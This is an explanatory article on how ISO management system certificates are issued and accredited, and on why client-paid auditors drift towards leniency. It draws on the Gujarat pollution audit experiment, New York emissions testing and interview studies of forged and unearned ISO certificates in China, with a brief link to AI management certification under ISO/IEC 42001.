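# Certificate mills and weak accreditation in management system certification, and what they mean for AI audits

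## How a management system certificate is issued

In management system certification, one company audits how another runs part of its business and, if satisfied, issues a certificate that the client can show to customers and regulators. The auditing company is called a certification body, or often a registrar in the United States. Its auditors compare the client's management system with a published standard, usually one from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities, procedures and records that an organisation uses to run one area of its work, such as quality, environmental protection or information security. Accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain and ANAB in the United States, assess whether certification bodies are competent and impartial.

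In some industries, laws or contracts require companies to hold a certificate, and many other companies want one because it helps them sell. Certificate mills meet this demand by granting certificates after little or no real audit, while accreditation mills claim to accredit certifiers but have no recognised standing. Properly accredited certifiers can also audit badly. These problems now matter for artificial intelligence because certification bodies have begun to certify companies' AI management under a newer standard, ISO/IEC 42001.

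### Three standards

ISO 9001, the quality standard, requires an organisation to run its processes so that it consistently meets customer and legal requirements. It must also check its results, correct what went wrong and look for improvements. ISO published a new edition, ISO 9001:2026, on 16 September 2026, but Global ACI (2026), the worldwide association of accreditation bodies, allows accredited certifiers to issue new certificates to the 2015 edition until 31 March 2028. Existing 2015-edition certificates lapse after 30 September 2029, according to *ISO 9001 revision*, a guide from DNV, a large certification body. Most certificates a buyer sees in December 2026 will therefore still be to the 2015 edition.

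ISO 14001, the environmental standard, requires an organisation to work out how its activities affect the environment and which legal duties follow, and then to set objectives and procedures for managing those effects. It contains no emission limits, so the organisation chooses its own targets within the law. The current edition, ISO 14001:2026, was published in April. DNV's *New edition of ISO 14001 published* lists revisions that include new requirements for planning and managing changes, and more attention to biodiversity and natural resources. NSAI, Ireland's standards body, gives 15 April 2029 as the indicative expiry date for certificates to the 2015 edition.

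ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, requires an organisation to assess the risks to its information and treat them in a way that suits its needs. An annex lists possible safeguards, called controls, which the organisation must compare with those it has chosen to check that it has overlooked nothing necessary. The current edition dates from 2022, and the 2013 edition went out of use on 31 October 2025. According to *ISO 27001*, a guide by the security company Bright Defense, the annex contains 93 controls, and a 2024 amendment added text on climate change to the standard.

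### From the decision to the certificate

Oxbow Payroll is an invented firm with 60 staff that sells payroll software to mid-sized employers. A bank is ready to sign a contract with Oxbow but wants to see an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate first, so Oxbow's directors decide to get one.

Nobody in a firm of that size is likely to have built such a system before, so Oxbow buys help. It can hire a consultant, who interviews staff, drafts the policies and coaches the managers, or subscribe to a software platform that supplies template policies and automatically gathers records from the firm's computer systems. It can't buy this help from its certifier. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for certification bodies, forbids them to offer consultancy, since an auditor would then be reviewing the work of colleagues. Standards Malaysia's *MS ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015* (2017), an identical national edition, allows a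 certifier to run a general training course or explain what a requirement means, but not to write a client's manuals or tell the client how to solve a particular problem. If the consultant's firm has a relationship with the certifier, the usual remedy is a gap of at least two years between the end of the consultancy and certification. If a consultant advertises that certification will be faster or cheaper with a particular certifier, that certifier has to take action against the claim.

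Oxbow next settles the scope, meaning the sites, activities and products that the certificate will cover. It sells payroll software and an expenses app, which it acquired last year and which eight people run from another town. The app's records are badly kept, so the directors leave it out, which they may do as long as the stated scope makes the limits clear. Within the scope, Oxbow lists what could go wrong with its customers' data, judges how likely and how serious each event would be, and picks controls. It records its choices in a Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls a client applies and its reasons for leaving others out. For example, Oxbow leaves out the control on outsourced software development because it employs all its own programmers, and it records that reason. However, an organisation that claims conformity may not exclude any requirement in clauses 4 to 10, the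 body of the standard (ISO 2022, Scope section).

After working this way for some months, Oxbow audits itself. Someone who didn't build the system checks whether staff follow it, and the directors review the result. Small firms often pay an outsider to do this internal audit, but the certifier isn't allowed to do this for its own client either.

Next, Oxbow applies to a certification body. According to a training summary of ISO/IEC 17021-1 by IAS (2021), an American accreditation body, the certifier checks the scope Oxbow wants, the time the audit will need, the language, any threat to its own impartiality, and whether it has people who know the field. It then accepts or declines the application. If it accepts, it decides which skills the audit team needs and draws up a programme for the full three years.

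The initial audit has two stages. At stage 1 the auditor reads Oxbow's documents, confirms that the internal audit took place and judges whether the firm is ready. Amtivo's *The Three-Year ISO Certification Cycle*, a certifier's guide for clients, describes this stage as a chance for both sides to see whether the client is managing the scope and targets it has set for itself. A gap found at this stage does little harm, because Oxbow can close it before the auditor returns.

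In stage 2, the main audit, the auditor interviews staff, watches them work and asks for records. Suppose the auditor picks five people who left Oxbow during the year, asks when the firm closed their accounts, and finds one account that stayed open for three weeks. That is a nonconformity, a failure to meet a requirement. If the firm normally closes accounts on time and missed one, the auditor will grade it minor, because the system as a whole can still work. If nobody at Oxbow has been checking leavers' accounts, there is serious doubt that the control exists, and the grade is major. Several minor nonconformities around the same requirement can also add up to a major one. Choosing between the grades takes judgement. Oxbow has to correct a major nonconformity, and the certifier has to verify the correction before it can issue a certificate. For a minor one, Oxbow only needs an acceptable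 plan to correct it.

The auditor recommends whether to grant the certificate, but a person or panel at the certification body who took no part in the audit makes the decision. The certification body may not outsource this decision, and whoever makes it must understand the standard well enough to evaluate the audit team's findings.

If the decision falls on 1 March 2027, the three-year cycle starts that day. Oxbow has a surveillance audit in each of the first two years, shorter than the initial audit and covering only part of the system. In the third year, it has a recertification audit of the whole system before the certificate expires on 1 March 2030, and the cycle starts again. The certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate during the cycle.

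Some certifiers have issued certificates with an expiry date only one year ahead, so that clients have to pay for the next audit to keep a valid certificate. European Accreditation (2026), the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, ruled in March that this breaks ISO/IEC 17021-1, which requires the certificate to show three years where the cycle is three years. The certifiers said they wanted to make sure of payment and prevent misuse of three-year certificates, which suggests that some clients skip surveillance audits once they have the certificate.

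### Who checks whom

ISO writes standards but doesn't certify anyone, although people speak loosely of being "ISO certified". It doesn't allow companies to use its logo in connection with certification. One of its committees, CASCO, also writes the rules for the bodies that do the certifying, and the main one for management systems is ISO/IEC 17021-1. Besides the ban on consultancy and the steps of the audit, it covers how a certifier selects and monitors its auditors, guards its impartiality, handles complaints and keeps records. The 2015 edition is still in force. For certifiers that audit information security against ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024 adds requirements that ISO (2024) considers critical.

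An accreditation body checks whether a certifier follows these rules. Much of this work is document review. PAB's *Assessment Checklist for ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 + ISO/IEC 17021-3:2017* (2021), a 59-page form from the Philippine accreditation body, turns each clause into a question. The certifier describes its policy and cites where it appears in its manual, and the assessor adds findings or marks a point to check on site. Because documents can't show how an auditor behaves with a client, accreditation bodies also carry out witness audits, in which their assessors watch the certifier's auditors at work on a client's premises. IAF's *Self-Certification Is Not a Real Thing* (2017), an article by the quality consultant Denise Robitaille, describes both kinds of check and says that certifiers pay the accreditation body for its assessments, plus a fee for each certificate they issue. Oxbow likewise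 pays the certifier that judges it, and ISO/IEC 17021-1 lists the client's payment among the potential threats to impartiality.

ISO/IEC 17011 sets requirements for the competence and impartiality of accreditation bodies themselves. Accreditation bodies evaluate one another against this standard, with no single inspector enforcing it worldwide. Those that pass can sign a recognition arrangement under which each accepts the others' accreditations as equivalent. Until the end of 2025, the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran such arrangements for certification, and another association, ILAC, ran them chiefly for laboratories. Global ACI took over the work of both in January 2026.

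IAF's *Market Surveillance Visits to Certified Organizations* (2012) explained that one level of the recognition arrangement covers the general rules for certifiers and another covers particular standards. An accreditation body may therefore be recognized for quality certification but not for information security. A certifier's accreditation is limited in the same way. For that reason, UKAS's *Validating Management System Certificates* (2021) advises buyers to check separately whether the accreditation body has signed the arrangement for the standard in question, whether the certifier's accreditation covers that standard, and whether the certifier confirms the certificate.

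Nearly all of this is voluntary. Oxbow could hire a certifier that has no accreditation, and in most places that certifier could legally issue an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. UKAS points out that there is also no restriction on who can become an accreditation body, so an unrecognised certifier can find an equally unrecognised accreditor or set one up. ISO tells buyers that a certifier without accreditation may still be reputable. The IAF article calls unaccredited certificates of "questionable value", but allows that some of the auditors behind them do good work. The IAF was the accreditation bodies' association and had an interest in the answer, but it is right that a buyer looking at an unaccredited certificate has no outside check on how the issuer reached its decision. Oxbow could also skip certification and declare that it follows the standard, which would be honest and cheap, but the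 bank would probably not accept the declaration.

### What the certificate covers

When the certifier issues Oxbow's certificate, it vouches for Oxbow's management system. According to the introduction of ISO/IEC 17021-1, certification demonstrates that the system conforms to specified requirements, can consistently achieve the client's stated policy and objectives, and is effectively implemented. Because the client sets its own policy and objectives, a factory with an ISO 14001 certificate may pollute more than an uncertified one, provided it obeys the law and manages its emissions as the standard prescribes. A manufacturer with an ISO 9001 certificate may consistently make a mediocre product if that is what its customers ordered. Oxbow's directors may decide to accept a security risk and record the decision, and the auditor has no general power to overrule them.

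A certificate also doesn't mean that nothing will go wrong. ISO/IEC 17021-1 notes that an audit can't guarantee full conformity, because auditors examine only samples. The client remains responsible for conforming to the standard. If thieves copy Oxbow's payroll data a week after the audit, the theft alone doesn't prove the certificate false.

A certifier that issues a certificate is vouching for more than paperwork. It is also stating that the management system is effectively implemented, which is a factual claim about what people do on an ordinary working day. A certifier that has only read the policies has no basis for making that claim.

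All these statements hold only within the certificate's scope, a limit that is easy to miss. A certificate normally names the client, its sites and the activities and products covered. Some scopes are wide. DigiCert, which issues the digital certificates that browsers use to recognise websites, obtained ISO/IEC 27001 certification in October 2026 for operations in 11 countries and a remote workforce (Sugue, 2026, *DigiCert wins ISO 27001 certification for security systems*). Oxbow's scope is narrow and leaves out its expenses app, so a customer who buys the app after seeing the certificate on Oxbow's website is relying on an audit that did not cover it.

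### The size of the market

The best count of certificates is the yearly ISO Survey. Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026) reports more than 3.28 million valid certificates at the end of 2025, covering over 5.25 million sites. About half are for ISO 9001 (1,611,729). ISO 14001 has 739,390, and ISO 45001, the standard for health and safety at work, has 599,532. ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, has far fewer, with 96,709 in GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a digest of the previous year's results. A company that holds several certificates is counted once for each. IAF CertSearch, the online database in which buyers can look up accredited certificates, estimates that about 2,500 certification bodies issue certificates.

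The survey covers only certifiers accredited by a signatory of the recognition arrangement. It therefore leaves out forgeries and certificates from issuers that are unaccredited or accredited by a mill, and does not show how many of these are in circulation. A total of valid certificates also does not show how many applicants certifiers turned away.

Even for accredited certificates, the totals depend on who reports. The ISO 9001 figure fell by a third in 2023, and Kline's *ISO 9001 Certification Number* traces the fall to missing data from China. A year later it rose from 837,978 to 1,474,118, too steeply to reflect new audits alone. Germany may also be undercounted. GlobalSTD names CertSearch as the source of the 2024 figures, and Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS, does not require its certifiers to enter their certificates there. DAkkS's *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database*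 warns them that publishing a certificate without the client's written consent may breach their duty of confidentiality, and it classes certificates for information security and AI management among the particularly sensitive.

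## What happens when companies choose and pay their auditors

Oxbow chooses and pays its certifier, and can switch to another. The bank that asked for the certificate pays nothing towards the audit. It receives the certificate and perhaps the Statement of Applicability, but normally not the audit report, so it can't tell whether the auditor spent four days testing records or two days reading policies. A strict audit takes Oxbow time and money this year, while the harm from a lenient one may never happen and, if it does, falls on the bank or on employees whose pay records leak.

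In most private auditing, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, wrote that they knew of no market in which the audited company didn't hire its auditor directly, and they mention ISO 14001 certification as one use of such audits. Some clients want a rigorous audit. A firm that has just had a data breach, for example, may hope that the auditor finds the next weakness before attackers do. But a client that needs the certificate only to win a tender has no use for findings, and certifiers depend on income from both kinds of client.

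### The value of a lenient audit

Some arithmetic with invented figures gives an idea of how strong the temptation is. Suppose Oxbow's certifier could save $2,000 of audit work by testing fewer records, and the easier audit would raise the chance of keeping Oxbow as a client from 0.8 to 0.9. If Oxbow stays, it will bring in $6,000 of margin over the years ahead. Leniency is then worth $2,000 plus a tenth of $6,000, or $2,600. Against this the certifier has to set the risk of getting caught. Leniency pays whenever

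s + r × M > p × L

where s is the work saved, r the rise in the chance of keeping the client, M the future margin from that client, p the chance that somebody detects the leniency, and L what the certifier then loses. If p is 1%, L has to exceed $260,000 per lenient audit before the certifier does better by auditing properly. If p were 10%, $26,000 would be enough.

Losing Oxbow would cost the certifier only $6,000, so the deterrent has to come from outside the relationship. An accreditation body could suspend the certifier, or its other clients could leave. Of the $2,600, $2,000 is saved work, so a certifier would gain that much by skipping it even with no fear of losing Oxbow. The calculation measures only the financial temptation. It leaves out conscience and professional pride, which surely restrain many auditors, so it can't be used to predict how many certifiers would skip the work.

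### When reputation keeps a certifier honest

Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, derives the conditions under which reputation deters a certifier from capture, meaning accepting a client's offer to buy a false result. A certifier that sells one false result collects a single payment but risks all the future earnings that depend on its being trusted, so it stays honest only if those earnings are large. Strausz concludes that honest certification needs high prices, possibly higher than a monopolist would otherwise charge, and that it favours large certifiers so strongly that the market tends towards a single one.

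With the invented figures, a certifier with 100 clients like Oxbow has $600,000 of future margin to lose. If leniency carries a 1% chance of losing all of it, the expected loss is $6,000, well above the $2,600 gained, so honesty is more profitable. For a certifier with 30 such clients, the expected loss is only $1,800, so leniency is more profitable. If price competition cuts the margin per client from $6,000 to $2,000, the gain from leniency falls slightly, to $2,200, but the large certifier's expected loss falls to $2,000, so it also does better by being lenient.

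In Lizzeri's *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (1999), competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure. A monopoly certifier that can choose what to reveal does best by announcing only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and it still captures a large share of the gains from trade. This seems to contradict Strausz's view of competition, but the two results are compatible because Lizzeri studies how much a certifier chooses to tell buyers, while Strausz studies whether telling them the truth is profitable.

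Management system certifiers have little room for the kind of competition that helps in Lizzeri's model. They don't design the test. *Certification Design with Common Values*, a later theoretical paper, uses ISO as an example of this separation between test design and certification. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate also reports a pass in much the same words whoever issues it. Certifiers can still compete on price, service and how thoroughly they audit, but the bank can't observe how thorough they are.

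Reputation also deters lax audits only if exposure drives clients away. Oxbow would leave a disgraced certifier if the bank stopped accepting its certificates, but otherwise it would have no reason to move, and a reputation for easy audits might even bring the certifier new business.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how client payment affects auditors comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 its High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired an audit firm, whose staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and waste water, and reported to the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The scheme included safeguards against conflicts of interest. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every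 two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification.

Duflo and colleagues found that these rules achieved little. Plants that reported a payment paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the sample, cost roughly 40,000. Auditors could hardly have charged so little without skipping some measurements.

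With the regulator's help, the researchers put all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat into a two-year experiment covering 2009 and 2010. They chose about half by lot and changed four things for them:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
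- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure a random 20% of the readings again, typically about ten days after the audit. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

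The remaining plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges measured pollution at a sample of these plants too, without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' measurements under both systems.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while back-checks found that 59% did. About 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the back-check readings. Auditors seem to have written down numbers that would pass without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

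The new arrangements cut these false passes by about 80% but didn't end them. At treated plants, 39% of the particle readings still fell in the band just under the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when the researchers assigned and paid it than when the plant did. The drop therefore wasn't simply due to the experiment attracting better auditors.

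The plants then began to pollute less. About six months after the last audit visits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at treated plants than in the comparison group. The reduction was mainly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limits barely changed. The dirtiest plants had the most reason to cut pollution because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group also strongly affect the average. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations, although they argue that the extreme readings were genuine because the same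 plants had long records of violations.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes caused the results, because every treated plant got all four together and the sample was too small to test them separately. Accuracy pay may have contributed. Reported pollution at treated plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began, and nothing similar happened at the other plants. But the researchers did not randomise the timing, and something else may have changed at that moment.

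They also argue that the parts depend on one another. Auditors could have kept the higher fee and gone on inventing readings if there had been no back-checks, and a reputation for leniency would still have won them customers if they had not been assigned at random. In Oxbow's case, using the invented figures, random assignment removes the $600 the certifier gains from a better chance of keeping the client, but it leaves the $2,000 saved by skipping work, which only checking can put at risk.

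Gujarat later changed its scheme to reduce conflicts of interest, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). India's national Environment Audit Rules of 2025 only partly address such conflicts. Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025) lists random assignment of auditors as a main feature, but Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* describes it as only a possibility. Mongabay India reports that companies may also hire auditors for their own compliance checks. The rules leave the method of payment to later government guidelines.

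### Car tests in New York

Gujarat's auditors competed on price as well as leniency. New York State fixes what garages may charge for a vehicle emissions test, which was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere during the years studied. Drivers choose the garage, and a garage that keeps a driver happy can earn far more from repairs than from the test.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million car tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same facility the next year. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised the chance that a car passed by about 0.09 percentage points, after adjusting for the car's age, mileage, make and model and for the neighbourhood. Only 7% of cars fail, so this is roughly one extra pass for every hundred cars that should have failed. The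 first competitor probably has about three times this average effect. The researchers estimate that there were at least 39,000 extra passes over the four years.

Better-maintained cars or more skilled mechanics are unlikely to explain why facilities with more competitors nearby passed more cars. Facilities that tested only their own fleets, such as those of city governments and utilities, had no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours. The effect also appeared in cars built before 2001, for which the rules made it easier to erase fault codes before a test, and almost disappeared in newer ones. New facilities with no rival nearby were stricter than established ones, but their pass rates rose about four times as fast with each added competitor.

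In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks of these garages, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. The pattern of leniency appeared despite this supervision, which fits the inequality if each false pass was unlikely to be discovered.

Bennett and colleagues warn that their results don't definitively prove cause, because owners decide where to open a garage and may choose places that differ in ways the data don't record. Still, the study provides evidence that isn't available from Gujarat, because no garage could undercut another and leniency was one of the few things left to offer. A fixed fee for certification would stop certifiers from bidding down audit time to win a contract, but clients could still look for the easiest auditor.

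### How ISO auditors explain their own independence

*Indépendance des auditeurs et enjeux éthiques de la certification* (Dogui, 2013), unlike the previous two studies, concerns management systems. This doctoral thesis is based on interviews with 36 Canadians involved in ISO 14001 certification, including auditors, managers of certification bodies, accreditation inspectors, consultants and environmental managers at client companies.

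Most of them defended the current way of paying auditors. They said that the user of a service should pay for it, and that auditors were bound by contracts and codes of ethics. They also said that the auditor took no part in negotiating the fee, and that the client owed it whether or not the certificate was granted. A fee owed either way is not a bribe for passing the current audit. But owing the fee either way doesn't affect whether the client will come back, and the whole $600 in the invented example depends on that.

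The interviews also revealed behaviour that is hard to reconcile with these assurances. Auditors often adapted their conduct to the client's size and economic situation. No formal rules limited how long an auditor could stay with a client, so this depended largely on the client's wishes. People on both sides saw advantages in long relationships, because an auditor who knows the system wastes less time and can ask better questions, but they also saw that familiarity makes auditors less critical. Dogui suggests changing the auditor after six years.

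Gendron and colleagues used the same set of interviews in *ISO auditing and the construction of trust in auditor independence* to describe how practitioners reassured themselves. The practitioners told stories, relied on stereotypes, distanced themselves from the threat and pointed to procedures, which together produced a "culture of comfort". The researchers found little self-criticism.

Thirty-six interviews can't show how many audits are lenient. People also tend to describe their own integrity favourably, so the interviewees' admissions are more believable than their assurances. The study is most useful for showing how the profession defends its independence. If both auditors and accreditation inspectors assume that procedures ensure independence, they have less reason to look for cases where the procedures failed.

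### The certifiers' reply

Certifiers can argue that they have more to lose than a corner garage because their business depends on their reputation. ISO/IEC 17021-1 also requires them to manage threats to their impartiality and forbids them from offering consultancy to clients. Each of these safeguards helps somewhat.

In a companion paper, *What Does Reputation Buy?*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested the effect of reputation by measuring the accuracy of 17 audit firms that plants in Gujarat hired under the old system. Fifteen under-reported pollution on average, seven of them by a statistically significant margin, but a few firms reported accurately and stayed in business. The accurate firms seem to have earned more. A firm three-quarters of the way up the accuracy ranking received about 12% more per audit than one a quarter of the way up, although with so few firms this could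 be chance. Plants that hired the more accurate of these two firms received 22% fewer costly penalties.

The researchers' best explanation is that cleaner plants hired honest auditors to show the regulator that they had nothing to hide. Reputation can therefore sustain honest auditors even in a bad market, but here it did so only in a small part of the market. It also depended on the regulator being able to tell good auditors from bad, which its head said the board could do. If a bank's purchasing department only checks whether a supplier holds an accredited ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, Oxbow has no reason to pay extra for a demanding certifier, though it would if the buyer named the certifiers it trusts.

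The impartiality rules are harder to assess, because nobody has compared certifiers that follow them with similar ones that don't. The rule that someone outside the audit team must decide on the certificate should stop an auditor from passing a friend who doesn't qualify. It offers less protection against superficial audits, because the decision-maker relies mostly on what the team recorded and works for the company that saves the $2,000. Gujarat limited auditors' tenure and could take away their certification, but auditors still invented readings when nobody checked them.

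The ban on consultancy is the best of the three replies because it removes a temptation found in both studies. Gujarat's auditors could also sell environmental consulting, and plants that bought it spent more on it, on average, than others paid for an audit. New York's garages wanted the repair work. If a certifier can't design Oxbow's management system, less of its future income depends on Oxbow's goodwill, so M in the inequality is smaller. M isn't zero, because the certifier still hopes for the surveillance audits, the next three-year cycle, and perhaps certification to a second standard. The ban also doesn't change how much the certifier saves by doing a shorter audit.

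### From pollution and cars to management systems

Duflo and colleagues believe that poor incentives to tell the truth exist in every market of this kind, but they say their findings may not hold in other sectors. The same incentive exists in certification, because a company that chooses and pays its certifier can reward leniency just as a dye works or a driver can. But figures such as the 29% of false readings in Gujarat can't be used to estimate how many ISO certificates are undeserved.

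Some differences between certification and the Gujarat audits favour certification. A Gujarat plant that exceeded the limit might need expensive equipment or face closure, so it had a strong incentive to get a false reading. Oxbow can usually correct a nonconformity in a few weeks and keep its certificate, which makes an honest finding easier to accept. Accreditation bodies also observe certifiers at work, but these witness audits are a weaker test than unannounced back-checks because the auditor knows an assessor is watching.

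Leniency is also harder to catch in management system certification than in pollution audits. A second team can measure pollution again to check a reading, but two honest auditors can disagree about whether a late account closure is a minor or a major nonconformity. A lenient auditor can also choose an easier sample without putting anything false in the report. This lowers the chance of detection, p, and raises the penalty needed to deter leniency. It is also difficult to design a scheme that pays auditors for accuracy, since there is no agreed reading to compare with theirs. Studies of auditors who inspect supplier factories are a closer comparison for this kind of judgement than studies of pollution readings.

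Back-checks could still work for the factual part of an audit. A second auditor could visit Oxbow unannounced, draw a fresh sample of leavers and check when the firm closed their accounts. If the first auditor reported that the control worked and the second found half the accounts still open, the difference would need explaining. Random assignment would need more adaptation. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs, as in financial auditing. Oxbow's certifier would need similar time, so a full three-year cycle would be a natural length.

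## Forged, unaccredited and unearned certificates

Even without a lenient auditor, Oxbow could get a certificate cheaply by forging one, buying one from an issuer that no accreditation body supervises, or satisfying an accredited certifier with documents that nobody at the firm uses.

Heras-Saizarbitoria and Boiral (2019), in *Faking ISO 9001 in China*, sorted such certificates into four types. Between September 2014 and January 2016 they held in-depth interviews with 40 senior quality managers, consultants and auditors who worked in China or with Chinese suppliers. They recruited them partly by snowball sampling, in which people already interviewed suggest others. The four types are:

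- Counterfeits, which are copies of a genuine certificate with the company's name, and often the number, changed.
- Unaccredited certificates, which come from certifiers that hold no accreditation.
- Paperwork certificates, which an accredited certifier issues although the client has produced only basic documents, often copied from elsewhere.
- Certificates for unused systems, where a consultant has written a fuller system for the client, and staff keep up records for the auditor but don't work by it.

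The researchers call all four fake. That is too harsh on unaccredited certificates, because a certifier without accreditation may still do a proper audit. Two of the consultants they interviewed also objected that accreditation isn't mandatory.

### Forged certificates

A forger needs only an image editor and a genuine certificate to copy. ANAB publishes notices about misuse of its name and symbol, and those from 2011 to 2024 include forged ISO 9001 certificates in the names of companies in China, California, Birmingham and Barcelona. Some contained mistakes that a careful buyer would notice. One certificate cited ISO 9001:2005, an edition that never existed, and another was valid for five years when the maximum is three. Other forgeries were harder to spot. Someone in Ecuador removed the expiry date of April 2009 from a certificate that had once been genuine, and another forger reused the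 number of a real certificate whose holder was no longer certified.

The buyer is the main victim, but the company named on the certificate may be a victim too. Third parties also sell counterfeit certificates, and Heras-Saizarbitoria and Boiral point out that not every firm knows what it has bought.

Forgery is most tempting when buyers are in a hurry. According to *The Currency of Credibility* (Ramaley, 2021), many companies faked certificates to ISO 13485, the quality standard for medical devices, in 2020 to sell protective equipment, ventilators and Covid-19 tests to governments. Companies may have less need to forge in ordinary times. About 70% of the people interviewed in China thought that counterfeits were not the majority of fake certificates there, because companies could so easily get a certificate from a real certifier.

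One case in ANAB's notices falls between forgery and careless supervision. Certech, an accredited certifier based in Canada, used a subcontractor in Korea that issued certificates in Certech's name without Certech's knowledge. Certech ended the agreement in August 2011 and withdrew all its certificates in Korea, probably including some that clients had properly earned.

### Unaccredited certifiers and accreditation mills

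Unaccredited certification is usually legal because the law treats a certificate as little more than a private company's opinion. Anyone can buy a copy of ISO 9001, assess a client against it and issue a certificate. ISO does not license certifiers, so it has no licence to revoke. An issuer is more likely to break the law by lying about its status, for example by printing the UKAS symbol on a certificate when UKAS has never accredited the issuer.

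Some industries and governments are stricter. The aerospace and car industries accept only accredited certificates to their own versions of the quality standard. China requires certifiers to hold government approval for the fields they work in. Under a 2008 EU regulation, each member state appoints a single national accreditation body with public authority. Heras-Saizarbitoria and Boiral think this could discourage unaccredited certificates. It should at least make bogus accreditors easier to recognise, but the regulation doesn't require every certifier to seek accreditation.

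A buyer may check that a certifier is accredited without checking who accredited it, and an accreditation mill allows a certificate mill to pass that check. In the simplest arrangement, the owner of a certificate mill sets up a second organisation with an official-sounding name and has it accredit the first. The certificate then carries two logos, which makes the certifier look independently supervised. One interviewee described the typical owner as "just a man with a printer". Another said the owners were usually local consultants who sold advice, certification and accreditation as one package, sometimes to clients who didn't realise what they were getting.

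UKAS's *Buyer beware!* names eight organisations that falsely claim its accreditation or have issued certificates with its symbols. UKAS places six of them in China, including one that presents itself as UKAS's Chinese operation, although UKAS has no office there. Another, UK Certification and Assessment Ltd, gives a London address that is only a registered-office service, and UKAS believes it operates from India. It cites accreditation from United Akkreditering Forum Ltd, which looks like an accreditation mill. UKAS doesn't identify the forum's owners, though, so the common ownership that interviewees described remains unproven here. ANAB has also caught organisations in India, Malaysia and Indonesia using its symbol without permission.

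The bank is deceived if it takes Oxbow's certificate for an accredited one, but not if Oxbow tells it that the certifier has no accreditation and the bank accepts that. Oxbow may also have believed that the certificate was accredited, and would then have paid for one that its customers reject.

### Accredited certificates that nobody earned

Heras-Saizarbitoria and Boiral judged that paperwork certificates are probably the most common type in China. The client typically has a quality manual and some general procedures, but nothing about how its own staff do their jobs. One interviewee reported an offer of ISO 9001 certification for the equivalent of 6,000 euros. Some interviewees said that legally established certifiers offered certificates in 7 to 10 days, though most put the time at about three months or less. The researchers say that building and certifying a system takes 12 to 18 months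 on average.

Close to 90% of the interviewees mentioned lax audit requirements. About 70% said surveillance or renewal audits might happen without a visit to the company, particularly for paperwork certificates. One described a firm that helped clients set up their management systems and then audited them, which ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids.

A consultant who sat on a certifier's advisory board recalled that, within a few weeks of opening, the certifier's Chinese office sent some 700 certificates to the United States for approval. The American office recognised them as fakes, shut the Chinese office and reported it. One interviewee doubted that every certifier would have done the same, since the certifier could have said nothing and kept the money.

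A certifier that issues a paperwork certificate knows, or could easily find out, that it has tested almost nothing. It deceives the buyer and its own accreditation body. When a client has a system it doesn't use, the client may deceive the auditor as well. Suppose Oxbow is meant to review every month who has access to payroll data, and a manager fills in twelve months of reviews on the weekend before the audit. An auditor who visits the office and reads the file will find twelve signed reviews. To discover that they were filled in later, the auditor would have to ask the staff named in them what they did, or check when the documents were created. A certifier can stop issuing paperwork certificates by insisting on real visits, but it needs more thorough audits to detect a system that nobody uses.

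### Why the interviews give no rate

One interviewee, an auditor of supply chains for American clients, said that 50% of certificates were fake. Another, an international consultant, said that 75% did not comply with the rules for accredited certification. Each figure is one person's guess, and they measure different things. The auditor presumably saw the suppliers that American clients were worried enough to audit. The interviewees were also found by snowball sampling, and people who are troubled by fake certificates are likely to recommend others who feel the same. The 70% and 90% figures are shares of interviewees who raised a point, not shares of certificates.

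A reader commenting on Ramaley's 2021 article read too much into the study, taking it to mean that over a third of the world's roughly 800,000 certificates to the 2015 edition of ISO 9001 might be fraudulent. That would require practically all of China's nearly 300,000 ISO 9001 certificates to be fake, which the researchers never suggested.

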